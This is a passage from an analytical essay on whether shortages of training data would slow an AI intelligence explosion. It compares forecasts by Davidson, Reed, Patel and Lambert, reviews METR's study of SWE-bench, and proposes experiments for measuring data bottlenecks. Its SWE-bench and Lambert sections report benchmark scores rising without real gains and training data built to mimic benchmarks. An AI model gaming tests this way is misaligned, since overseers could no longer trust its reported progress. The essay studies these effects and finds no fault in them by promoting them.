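Davidson also describes a case where passing the ceiling would strengthen the acceleration. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, past progress already includes a small extra slowdown each year. These slowdowns would end above the ceiling, so r would be higher than past trends suggest. He thinks a sudden increase in difficulty is more likely, because making data from scratch is so different from collecting it. If difficulty kept rising at the same rate above the ceiling as below it, forecasts based on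 past trends would already include the effect.

### Sample efficiency as a way out

Better sample efficiency is the strongest reason to expect the handicap to shrink. If a model can learn a new technique from a tenth as many examples, AI has to write only a tenth as many, and the same reduction applies to every later invention. New algorithms are also easy to test, because a company can choose a skill it already has plenty of data on, hold back most of that data, and measure how well the algorithm learns from the rest.

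Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks developers have mostly used more and better data. He points out that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a common RL method has a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. Davidson is also unsure how much training has improved. He is more hopeful about in-context learning, where a model learns from its prompt without retraining, but thinks it would have to improve greatly.

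In a direct reply to Davidson, a reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that accelerating progress without more compute may be difficult or impossible until AI is about as sample-efficient as people. The reader reasoned that research taste goes out of date as the field advances, so a researcher has to keep updating it from a small number of new results. If so, AI's lower sample efficiency might be enough of a handicap to prevent an explosion from starting, rather than only delay it.

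Wang and colleagues found that models predict research results much better when they have records of similar experiments. This gives the objection some support, since a new method starts without such records. But Claude Opus 5 also made useful predictions without them, so AI's taste may get worse when the field changes but still be useful. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how long human experts can still step in.

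### Would the steps get shorter anyway?

Davidson's conclusion depends on each step taking less time than the last when data is plentiful. Otherwise, there is no acceleration for a data shortage to stop. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it about equally likely that a data shortage would stop acceleration or only delay it. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An explosion needs fast improvement in both. Very efficient AI would still have to wait for people to do the tasks it couldn't, while AI that could do more tasks without becoming more efficient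 would have to spread the same compute over more tasks.

Tadepalli's central estimate of the return to research is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceed 1, the level needed for acceleration, but the uncertainty is large, and an explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Chan and colleagues are more optimistic, citing Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research.

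The next table shows how much the data handicap could grow before cancelling the acceleration, assuming that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency and that the handicap grows steadily.

| Estimate of r | Time for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the last | Growth in the handicap that cancels acceleration, over a thousandfold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 (Tadepalli, efficiency) | 96% | 1.6 times |
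| 1.2 (Chan and colleagues, low) | 89% | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 (Chan and colleagues, high) | 72% | 27 times |

If r is 1.9, the handicap can grow a great deal without stopping acceleration, but if r is 1.07, it has to stay almost constant. In the 1.07 case, acceleration would stop if a kind of data that had contributed 7% of past efficiency gains stopped improving altogether.

The effect of a data shortage also depends on what it slows. If missing data mainly kept AI from taking over new research tasks, it would reduce the return for capability. Tadepalli's central estimate of that return could fall by about 70% and still be above 1. If the shortage instead made efficiency harder to improve, the estimate for efficiency could fall much less before reaching 1.

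### Evidence from recent progress

Davidson expects the slowdown to be small, partly because software progress plausibly hasn't slowed in areas where training data is already nearing the human-quality ceiling. But he also believes that the difficulty rises suddenly at the ceiling. If it does, we wouldn't expect a slowdown until data had passed the ceiling, so steady progress below it would be weak evidence that the slowdown will be small.

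METR has since gathered evidence inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in that conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

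Outsiders can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions another doubt, that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer this, since a company also uses compute to run experiments and generate data.

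The investigation is still some evidence against a severe data shortage at Anthropic today, but it is a weaker test of Davidson's argument. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, where RL can already produce better examples than people can. Anthropic's researchers also use AI mostly as an assistant, so the company hasn't yet had to rely on AI-made data about techniques that only AI understands.

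### Delay before the explosion starts

Davidson is much less confident about the period before AI matches human researchers. He accepts that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, depending on how well skills learned through RL carry over to other tasks.

His estimate that data shortages would at most double the length of the explosion doesn't include this delay. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to match human researchers in three years and reach superintelligence one year later. If the explosion took two years instead of one, superintelligence would arrive after five years instead of four. If a data shortage also delayed the start of the explosion by four years, superintelligence would arrive after nine.

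The explosion could begin before a company fills every gap in its data. Davidson expects people to keep doing the parts of research with little data, while AI does most of the rest. Without people, AI would have to rely on constant testing and a lot of extra thinking, which he describes as a major drag on its work. But people working at human speed could limit how much research speeds up until AI learns to do those parts too.

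## The case that the needed data comes only from real-world use

AI companies could automate their own research and still have little data on most other work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed argues that they can get this data only by putting AI to work across the economy, so even a data centre full of excellent AI researchers would not quickly produce superintelligence in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed expects an AI isolated from real-world use to keep raising its scores on its developer's tests without becoming much better at the work the tests are meant to measure.

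### Practice, data and simulation

The argument starts from the idea that AI gets good at whatever it can practise, which would explain why its abilities are so uneven. Reed writes that an AI model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. He doesn't think RL has changed this, because developers use it to fix one weakness at a time. At Mechanize, a single engineer might spend a week on an environment for one observed failure. If skills learned through RL carried over widely, he would expect AI companies to have demonstrated it by now. The lack of such a demonstration is fairly weak evidence, since the companies publish little about their training.

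Reed then argues that AI companies have no practice data for most jobs. The internet has plenty of text about running a company or winning an election, but most of it is description and advice rather than a record of the steps. He compares training on this text to using chess commentary to train AlphaZero, an AI that mastered chess by playing against itself. Coding is the main exception, because programmers work in text and leave it behind. Reed guesses that without the internet, the same progress in coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. At $50 an hour, even ten billion hours would cost $500 billion. He thinks most other fields are now where coding would be without the internet.

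One of his examples is the card game Dominion. Claude can write convincing strategy advice for it but isn't great at playing it, which shows that advice is a poor substitute for practice. But a company could have its AI play millions of games on its own computers, so the example doesn't show that practice requires customers.

Reed argues that better sample efficiency can't help if there is nothing to learn from. He is fairly confident that no AI company has data on which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. AI could assist with the design, but he doubts that it could produce a better drone without advice from soldiers or the chance to see prototypes crash. His argument holds where there is no data, since an AI that learns from one example instead of a thousand still needs that one. But many jobs do have some data, and a much better learner could get more out of manuals, videos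 and old company records, as people do before they start a job.

Reed gives two reasons why companies can't make up for missing data with simulations. One is that an AI can't judge success at something it doesn't yet understand. It could write a test of skill at running for president, but it couldn't tell whether a higher score meant a better candidate. The other is that some of the information doesn't exist yet. Customers show what they want by what they buy, and no simulation can include those choices before people have made them. Reed takes this point from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises. He illustrates it with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours, in which the strategies he plans for weeks are useless within about five minutes of the start.

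But people have the same problem. An entrepreneur also launches a product without knowing who will buy it, and somebody at Reed's table wins the game. To be superhuman, an AI only has to do better than people who lack the same information. Reed gives a good reason to expect an AI's first plans to fail in a field where it has no experience. It's less clear why it would then need many more attempts than people do.

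### What a coding benchmark leaves out

Reed argues that tests are unreliable substitutes for real work, and he cites a finding about SWE-bench Verified, the standard coding benchmark. He writes that software maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, would reject almost half of the solutions that "AI auto-graders" accept.

The original study is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Its automatic grader is a set of software tests, not an AI. METR had four maintainers from three of SWE-bench's 12 projects review 296 AI-written solutions from five models. It didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. To see how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34%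 approval would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. The difference is even larger when measured by task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes according to the tests, but this length drops to about 8 minutes when maintainers judge the solutions.

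Reed's number is therefore about right, but he also concludes that developers can raise benchmark scores without making more of the work acceptable. METR found one such case between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Many more solutions passed the tests, but the share that maintainers would accept barely rose because much of the new code was poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. Over the whole period, adjusted approval rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. METR considers this weak evidence of a real difference because the result depends on which models the analysis includes.

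METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had only one attempt, without the feedback human developers usually get, and METR thinks better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The models are all from 2024 and 2025.

METR got the missing judgements from four people without deploying anything, which matters even more for Reed's argument. An AI company could pay hundreds of maintainers to do the same and train its models on their decisions. The study shows that automatic tests leave out part of what people want, but it doesn't show that only customers can supply that information.

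AI companies may also be making benchmarks less informative. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that they commonly pay for training data that looks almost identical to popular benchmarks. Scores can then rise quickly even if the model improves much less at other tasks. Reed fears something similar from automated researchers, but people are already doing this.

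### Whether ways of learning carry over

Davidson's main reply, in a piece for Forethought, is that AI researchers only have to invent a way of learning that can master jobs quickly later on, so they don't have to master every job while still inside the data centre. He distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the method behind AlphaZero can learn both games. The Transformer architecture, which researchers developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control.

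Davidson suggests that companies develop a learning method on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones. They could take a method that worked for mathematics and coding and test it on World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and old government computer systems. If it succeeded, he would expect it to work for real-world jobs too, and companies could check this on a few real tasks.

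Reed doubts that AI could recognise a good learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on. He argues that evolution had such a set when it produced human learning. Davidson draws the opposite lesson from evolution, which shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, yet the result was good enough for abstract mathematics and every modern job.

Evolution supports Davidson's argument less than it seems to, because people created modern jobs and shaped them around what people can learn. AlphaZero is also an easy case, because a computer can finish a game of chess or Go quickly and determine who won, while a manager may wait years to find out whether a decision was right. A method that transfers between tasks with quick, clear results might still do badly when results are slow and ambiguous.

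Self-driving cars are an example of that difficulty. Transformer cites a case study by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who point out that AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, while self-driving cars have taken decades despite a similar approach. Safety concerns and other practical limits slow each round of learning. The magazine Prospect reports that unusual situations on the road have caused further delays, and that the two researchers expect AI to take decades to transform most fields.

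Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools under human control. Their timeline mainly covers broad deployment, so it would be compatible with very fast progress inside a data centre. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both their claim that advanced AI would spread slowly and the idea that AI progress has strict speed limits. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who debated Narayanan in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, named transfer between tasks as one observation that might show which of them is right.

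Teenagers learn to drive quickly, so Davidson could reasonably answer that AI learns slowly because of its learning method, not because driving requires so much practice on the road. But a better learning method would not reduce the miles needed to prove that a car is safe. Suppose human drivers have a fatal accident once every 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a self-driving car is at least as safe, testers would need about 300 million miles without a fatal accident. With 10,000 cars each driving 100 miles a day, that would take 300 days. Simulated miles would help only if regulators trusted the simulation.

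### How inefficient current methods are

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that today's AI needs huge numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. He estimates that for each skill, at least hundreds of experts write examples and grading criteria and explain their reasoning. Physical work is even harder for AI to learn. A person can learn to control a robot arm remotely within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended tasks with robots.

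Larger models still wouldn't learn from as little data as people do. The usual formula for a language model's errors includes one term for the model's limited size and another for its limited data, and making the model infinitely large removes only the first. Patel calculates that this would cut the data needed for the same performance by a factor of about ten, which is far too little to match people.

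Patel still expects inefficient, even very expensive, training to be worthwhile for common office tasks, because a company trains a model once and can then use it in billions of sessions. Jobs that often involve new problems are harder to automate this way, and he includes software engineering among them. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

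Patel's argument is therefore about automating work with current methods. He leaves for a later essay the question of whether AI systems doing research could invent a more efficient method, despite being inefficient learners themselves. Davidson's forecast for the rest of the economy depends on their being able to do so.

### Four months of recordings

Davidson agrees with Reed that AI would need real-world data to learn real-world jobs, even after an intelligence explosion. He thinks companies could gather it quickly if everyone cooperated. He writes for Forethought that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras, which would give AI 300 years' worth of experience in that job within four months.

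The arithmetic is right, since 1,000 people working for a third of a year add up to about 333 years of work, or roughly 693,000 hours at 40 hours a week. The plan also looks affordable, because people could do their normal jobs while recording. A bonus of $10 an hour would cost about $7 million for each job, or $7 billion for 1,000 different jobs.

Whether 693,000 hours is enough depends on how efficiently the AI learns. A job that takes a person five years to master involves about 10,000 hours of experience, so the recordings would be enough for an AI that needs up to about 70 times as much experience as a person. Patel estimates that current AI needs thousands to millions of times as much. Reed's guess of at least ten billion hours for coding is more than 14,000 times what Davidson's volunteers would record. So the plan wouldn't work with today's methods, and Davidson doesn't say it would.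 It depends on the explosion having already produced an AI that learns much more efficiently.

The 300 years of recordings would also be split into four-month pieces. A thousand shop managers could record a thousand Christmas seasons, but none would record what happened to a shop over the following five years, and adding more managers wouldn't change that. Old accounts and emails might help if they linked past decisions to later results, but companies often don't record why they made a decision.

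Recordings may also miss skills that people can't put into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and a camera might not pick up what she noticed. In an interview with Transformer, Reed discussed a more ambitious version of the plan, in which every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera, explains each action and advises the AI when it gets stuck. He expects companies would need months of recordings just to begin, the first attempt would fail, and researchers would then need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. Davidson is less worried about messy recordings because people learn from messy experience too, but this again depends on AI learning about as well as people do.

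Recordings also show only what the workers did, not what would have happened if they had done something else. An apprentice watches for a while and then tries the job under supervision. Davidson himself expects AI to learn some roles by shadowing the one person who does them. Once the AI starts trying the job itself, the company has in effect deployed it, so part of the learning that Reed describes would still have to happen.

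Davidson worries more about getting consent than about recording time. A company might refuse to share its private data because that data may be its main competitive advantage. He suggests that AI companies could buy the data at a very high price or train a model that only the company supplying the data could use. A private model would protect the company's advantage, but AI would learn more slowly than if it could combine data from many companies.

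Some companies might hold out for more money even when a deal would benefit everyone. In a footnote in Forethought's newsletter, Davidson imagines a sandwich industry in which three companies earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, and the third can demand $4 for its data, which is now the scarce resource. An equal share of the $9 would be only $3, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to sell first.

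Davidson expects competition to end most of these standoffs, since companies would struggle against a rival that had automated its work. He guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion. Courts, public hospitals and government departments don't face the same pressure. Their recordings would also include patients and members of the public who hadn't agreed to take part. Davidson doubts that privacy law would be a strong barrier, because organisations already share sensitive data with cloud providers. But he accepts that it could cause real delays in heavily regulated industries.

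His guess of a year allows for some of these problems, but not many at once. Gathering the data would take two years if companies took a year to agree, the first four months of recordings taught the AI too little, and researchers then spent four months finding out why and another four recording again.

Reed and Davidson both think AI needs data from workplaces, and their remaining disagreement is about whether collecting it takes months or years. In a footnote, Reed considers an AI company that builds its own factories and has the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. He accepts that this might work, but says the explosion would then go only as fast as the company could involve itself in the real economy. Davidson's volunteers are a faster way of doing much the same thing.

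### Would AI research need this data too?

Reed's essay could be right about every other field even if AI research sped up enormously. Similarly, in Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI could accelerate in a narrow area but not a broad one. Reed himself treats coding as an exception, partly because an AI company uses its own coding tools every day, and says some legal, marketing and communications work may be one too.

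He went further when he spoke to Transformer, arguing that AI research includes many skills people learn only through experience, such as coordinating dozens of research projects, running enormous computer clusters and producing the chips for them. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done yet. He expects many small delays to stretch the takeoff by several years and doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing new paradigms.

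This claim is harder to defend than the one in his essay, because an AI company can observe its own research without any customer's permission. Chip production isn't part of a software intelligence explosion, so the TSMC example is weak evidence of how fast one would go. Long research projects are a better example, because their results can take years.

Lambert also expects a slow takeoff, but mostly for other reasons. In Interconnects in April 2025, he argued that AI progress depends on messy work with data, in which researchers follow hunches and sometimes get lucky. When he helped develop the Tülu 3 models, a small set of synthetic examples meant to teach instruction-following unexpectedly also improved mathematics and reasoning. He doubts that AI could find many such improvements by maximising a score.

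*Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026) accepts that AI has become central to AI development but predicts that progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. One reason is that AI agents are good at improving a single measure, while the best researchers balance many at once. Another is that extra agents add less and less. A researcher can make good use of three or four, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The essay predicts that AI systems will have the same problem when they direct other agents, and that company leaders will keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing.

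A reader who thinks a fast explosion is likely replied to Lambert's 2025 essay that *AI 2027* already allows for this, because its largest speedups come only after AI can do all of a researcher's job, including the messy work with data. On this view, Lambert gives reasons why AI may take a long time to reach that level, but not why progress would stay slow afterwards. His point about extra agents partly answers this objection, since it could still apply to AI systems that match the best researchers.

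Lambert's view is closest to Reed's on RL outside coding and mathematics. He expects it to resemble robotics, where progress is slow and laborious. Each real-world system allows different actions, so developers have to adapt either the task or the model. Real systems also keep changing, so a model might need constant retraining just to maintain its performance. Reed makes a similar point, which he credits to Herbie Bradley, that jobs may change as AI takes over parts of them, which would make recordings from before AI arrived partly out of date.

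### The takeoffs they predict

The table compares the forecasts. A dash means that the forecaster gives no clear answer.

| Forecaster | Phase | Length | What AI masters first | Role of customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Explosion and broad deployment | Data at most doubles the explosion, and most work in competitive industries follows within a year | AI research and related digital skills | Small during the explosion, but workplaces supply data afterwards |
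| Reed | Mainly broad deployment | No rapid superintelligence in all fields, and several extra years for the takeoff | Coding and other work that AI companies do for themselves | Essential, unless AI companies run the businesses themselves |
| Patel | Automating jobs with current methods | – | Common office tasks | Their payments justify expensive training |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Broad deployment | Decades for most fields | – | The pace of adoption limits AI's effects |
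| Lambert | Mainly the explosion | No fast takeoff, with fairly steady progress for a few years | Engineering, then routine AI research | Less important than human judgement and computing |

The length of Reed's takeoff depends heavily on how many industries AI can learn at once. He suggests that AI companies may take over industries one at a time, perhaps by running businesses themselves. If each industry takes two years to learn, a company that can work on only five at a time would need eight years to learn 20, while one that can work on all 20 at once would need two. Davidson assumes something closer to the second case, with millions of AI workers and many industries sharing data at the same time.

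The two forecasts also differ on when companies have reason to release their models. If Reed is right, a company that keeps its best AI secret can't get the data it needs, so the public would see AI learning one kind of work after another. If Davidson is right, a company could wait until the explosion was over and then send a much better learner into the economy. Reed therefore thinks policymakers may be paying too much attention to how AI companies use their models internally. He also thinks organisations with rare data have more bargaining power than they realise.

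Some powerful abilities can be developed without customers, though. Davidson expects companies to train AI in cybersecurity during an intelligence explosion, because the skill carries over to AI research. A company could therefore develop a superhuman hacker inside its data centre, even if its AI still lacked skills that depend on real-world use, such as running a restaurant.

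## Measurements that would tell the cases apart

Davidson and Reed disagree about how quickly AI companies can get the data they need. The companies could measure this but have published very little about it, so most of the figures come from journalists, suppliers and interviews.

The most detailed figures concern Mercor, a company that hires lawyers, doctors and other specialists to produce and check training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Some come from a financial document that The Information obtained and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarised in Chinese. Others come from Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.

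In the table below, "confirmed" means a company or its chief executive gave the figure publicly, though outsiders may not have checked it. "Reported" figures come from journalists or people in the industry, and "estimated" figures are calculations, projections or guesses.

| Figure | Amount | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' spending on outside data | Billions of dollars a year | Reported | Transformer |
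| Anthropic's possible spending on RL environments | Over $1 billion in a year, discussed in 2025 | Reported | Barber and Denain |
| OpenAI's research compute in 2026 | About $19 billion | Estimated | Barber and Denain |
| Share of compute used to generate data | About 20% | Estimated | Transformer |
| Mercor's revenue, first half of 2026 | $614 million | Reported | 茄子 |
| Mercor's yearly revenue at its mid-2026 pace | $2 billion | Confirmed | Outlook Business |
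| Mercor's payments to contractors | Over $4 million a day | Reported | Outlook Business |
| Price of one training task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Reported | Barber and Denain |
| Price of a software replica | $20,000 for a website, about $300,000 for a complex product | Reported | Barber and Denain |
| Compute used to train on one task | About $2,400 | Estimated | Barber and Denain, citing Mechanize |

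Anthropic only discussed spending $1 billion. That would be about 5% of what OpenAI spends on research compute, but Anthropic is the smaller company, so its own ratio was probably higher. The human contribution looks larger for a single task. If the task costs $200 to $2,000 and the compute costs $2,400, the task accounts for between 8% and 45% of the combined cost.

Mercor's revenue has been growing faster than compute. Its chief executive said in July 2026 that annualized revenue had doubled in four months. OpenAI's research compute was on course to double in a year. About 91% of Mercor's revenue came from AI developers. But Mercor may have taken business from competitors such as Surge AI and Scale AI. It also expected annualized revenue to reach only $2.8 billion by December, which would be much slower growth.

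Mercor's $4 million a day would buy 14.6 million hours a year at the $100 an hour that *AI 2027* assumes for recorded work. The scenario's fictional company buys 40 million by itself. This is only a rough comparison, because Mercor's actual hourly rates may be quite different.

Suppliers use a lot of AI too. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). If its roughly 400 employees earned $250,000 each on average, Mercor would spend $300 million a year on AI and over $1.4 billion on contractors, so human experts would still cost it far more than AI.

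The 20% guess for compute is harder to interpret, because an RL run produces data as it trains. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1's reasoning training used tens of millions of tokens (pieces of text) of human-made problems and answers, and generated trillions of tokens from them. People therefore supplied less than one token in 10,000, but the training could not have run without their problems, so token counts are a poor measure of how much a company depends on people.

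### Why spending is hard to interpret

A company that spends 5% of its research budget on data might not need much data, or it might want far more than it can get.

Economists would normally favour the first explanation. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard result that if a company buys its inputs as cheaply as possible, each input's share of spending equals its output elasticity. If data makes up 5% of spending, 1% more data would raise output by about 0.05%. The result assumes the company can buy more at the going price.

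A company's spending on rare experts may make their work look much less valuable than it is. Suppose a company employs 100 experts at $500,000 each and would have to offer $510,000 to attract one more. If it has to give everyone the same raise, the extra expert costs about $1.5 million. The company would then stop hiring even if another expert's work were worth $1.4 million, almost three times the salary.

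Sometimes a company can't buy the tasks it wants, and work that a supplier turns down doesn't appear in anyone's spending. One environment founder told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality kept the business from earning more.

Changes in spending can be misleading too. If a company spends $10 billion on chips and $1 billion on data, and chips become 30% cheaper, data's share of the total rises from 9% to 12.5% although the company is buying exactly what it bought before. Spending on outside suppliers can also fall because companies have hired their own data teams. Barber and Denain heard that this was happening more often, partly because companies want to keep their training priorities secret. Exclusive contracts, by contrast, raise prices. They cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, and some of the extra money pays for keeping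 the data from competitors.

We would learn more from spending on experts if we also knew their hours and hourly pay. If spending rises mainly because the same experts charge more, they are probably scarce. If companies buy many more hours without paying more for each, they can get as much expert time as they want. If hours and pay both fell while models kept improving, AI or better algorithms would probably be replacing the experts.

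In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect human labour to become more valuable shortly before full automation, because AI makes the remaining human work more productive. Experts' pay could therefore rise in *AI 2027*'s scenario as well as in Reed's, and the difference would appear only later.

### What each treatment predicts

The next table compares the three ways forecasts treat data. Forecasters haven't made most of the predictions in it, but the predictions follow fairly directly from the forecasters' assumptions. Growth models that leave data out yield no predictions about it, so their column lists what would have to happen for their forecasts to be right. A dash means that no reading exists.

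| Measurement | Data left out and assumed to keep pace | AI supplies data early | Outside data sets the limit | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data spending relative to compute | Roughly steady | Payments to people rise, then fall sharply after AI automates coding, while synthetic data uses more compute | Keeps rising, increasingly to pay for access to workplaces | Billions of dollars against tens of billions |
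| Expert pay for the same work | Little change | Falls once AI can do the work, perhaps after a brief rise | Rises for rare experts and owners of rare data | Contractors get 60% to 70% of what Mercor bills, but this doesn't reveal hourly pay |
| Human hours per environment of equal quality | Fall as fast as hours for other research tasks | Fall close to zero soon after automated coding | Fall for building, but much less for design and checking | Perhaps a week for one observed failure, by Reed's account of Mechanize |
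| Time from finding a weakness to repairing it | Shrinks in line with the research speedup | Falls to days or less | Stays at months or longer if the repair needs workplace data | – |
| Progress in fields with little data | Follows the general trend | Lags, then catches up within months of automated research | Lags until companies use AI in those fields | – |

The rapid growth in spending so far doesn't favour either of the last two treatments, since *AI 2027* also has its company paying billions for human recordings in early 2027. The two treatments start to differ after AI has automated coding. If companies still had to pay for most of the same work a year after that, the scenario's account of data would look wrong.

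Mercor's projections are slightly at odds with the idea that experts are getting scarcer. 茄子 reports that the company kept about 27% of its revenue after direct costs in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and expects to keep 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If experts were gaining bargaining power, we might expect their share of revenue to grow. But Mercor gave these projections to investors, and it could also keep a larger share by selling more software. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a startup that designs RL environments. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) notes that Mercor's chief executive had backed the startup himself, so the purchase is weak evidence of where the market is going.

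Repair time is probably the most informative measurement for the software intelligence explosion, because it covers the whole process from noticing a gap to training a better model. A company could measure it from when it records a failure to when a new model passes a fresh test of the same skill. It should also time each step, since faster building won't help much if defining the skill and checking the result still take weeks.

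The company would have to include weaknesses it never repaired, because otherwise it could appear to get faster at repairs by giving up on the hard ones. For example, it could report the fraction of weaknesses found each January that it had repaired by March and by June.

Developers can easily reduce the human hours spent per environment by making bad environments. A fairer measure would be the human hours spent per point of improvement on a hidden test. It should count new variations on a familiar task, which AI can already produce in bulk, separately from environments for skills that nobody has trained before.

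Researchers would have to choose the fields with little data in advance, so that nobody could pick the ones where AI happened to improve. Epoch AI suggests that specialist data is likely to be crucial when there is no reason to expect skills to transfer from other data and collecting the specialist data takes special knowledge, skills or equipment. Parts of nursing and factory maintenance might qualify. Progress there would mainly test Reed's argument about broad deployment, and would be weaker evidence of whether AI can improve its own research.

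### Separating better data from better algorithms

Data, algorithms and compute change together in companies' ordinary work, so measurements of that work will always be open to dispute. An experiment can change one of the three while holding the others fixed.

A company could start by training models with its 2023 and 2026 algorithms, each on both its 2023 data and its 2026 data. The hypothetical results below give the training compute each combination needs to reach the same score, with the 2023 algorithms on 2023 data set at 100.

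| | 2023 data | 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 algorithm | 100 | 50 |
| 2026 algorithm | 40 | 10 |

Better data alone halves the compute needed, and better algorithms alone reduce it by a factor of 2.5. Together they reduce it tenfold, rather than the expected fivefold, because the new algorithm makes better use of the new data. Measured in doublings, data accounts for 30% of the progress if we count its effect with the old algorithm, and 60% with the new one. At the lower value of r in the *AI 2027* model, a halt in data progress would end acceleration if data's share is 60%, but not if it is 30%.

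The company should repeat the comparison with models of several sizes. Cunningham and colleagues similarly want estimates of algorithmic efficiency at multiple scales, because some improvements work better in larger training runs.

### Freezing human data

The experiment with old datasets measures what data contributed while people were still supplying much of it. To test whether AI could supply it instead, a company could stop giving one research team new human data after a certain date. That team could still use everything collected earlier and generate as much data as it liked with AI. A second team, with the same compute and AI systems, would keep buying demonstrations, ratings and environments.

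If the second team's algorithmic efficiency tripled in a year and the first team's rose 2.4-fold, the first team would have made about 80% as much progress, measured in doublings. Repeating the experiment a year later with more capable AI would reveal more than the first result. If the figure rose from 80% to 95%, AI would be replacing human data. If it stayed at 80% even though AI had become much better at coding, the ability to produce code easily would not be enough to replace that data.

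The frozen team shouldn't train on new conversations with customers, because these contain human corrections. Its researchers also shouldn't copy methods that the other team discovered with new data. A short freeze might make human data look less important than it is, because the team could keep learning from old data it hadn't fully used. The final tests would still need human experts, especially for skills that no program can score.

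A small, accidental version of this has already happened. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026, and the work reportedly hadn't resumed by July. Outsiders can't learn much from the suspension, since Meta could turn to other suppliers and has invested in one of them, Scale AI.

### Comparing human-made and AI-made environments

Researchers could also train two copies of the same model, one in environments designed by people and the other in environments designed by AI. Wei and colleagues ran a similar comparison for software repair and found that training on AI-made bugs worked better. Researchers should extend the method to skills that have no existing public projects to start from.

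The result of comparing human-made and AI-made training tasks depends on whether researchers equalize total spending or only spending on tasks. Suppose human-made tasks cost $1,000 each, AI-made ones cost $100, and training on either takes $2,400 of compute per task. With $3.4 million in total, a company could train on 1,000 human-made tasks or 1,360 AI-made ones. Tasks that are ten times cheaper allow only 36% more practice because compute is most of the cost of using them. The AI-made tasks would therefore have to be nearly as good as the human-made ones to be worth using. If researchers equalized only the task budgets, the AI side would have a large advantage, because it would get ten times as many tasks and the extra compute needed to train on them wouldn't be counted.

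One experiment should give both sides the same number of tasks, to compare task quality. Another should give both the same total budget, to find out which a company would choose. People who built none of the environments should supply the tests for both experiments, and human reviewers should check a sample of the successful answers, as software maintainers did for METR.

### Varying the budgets

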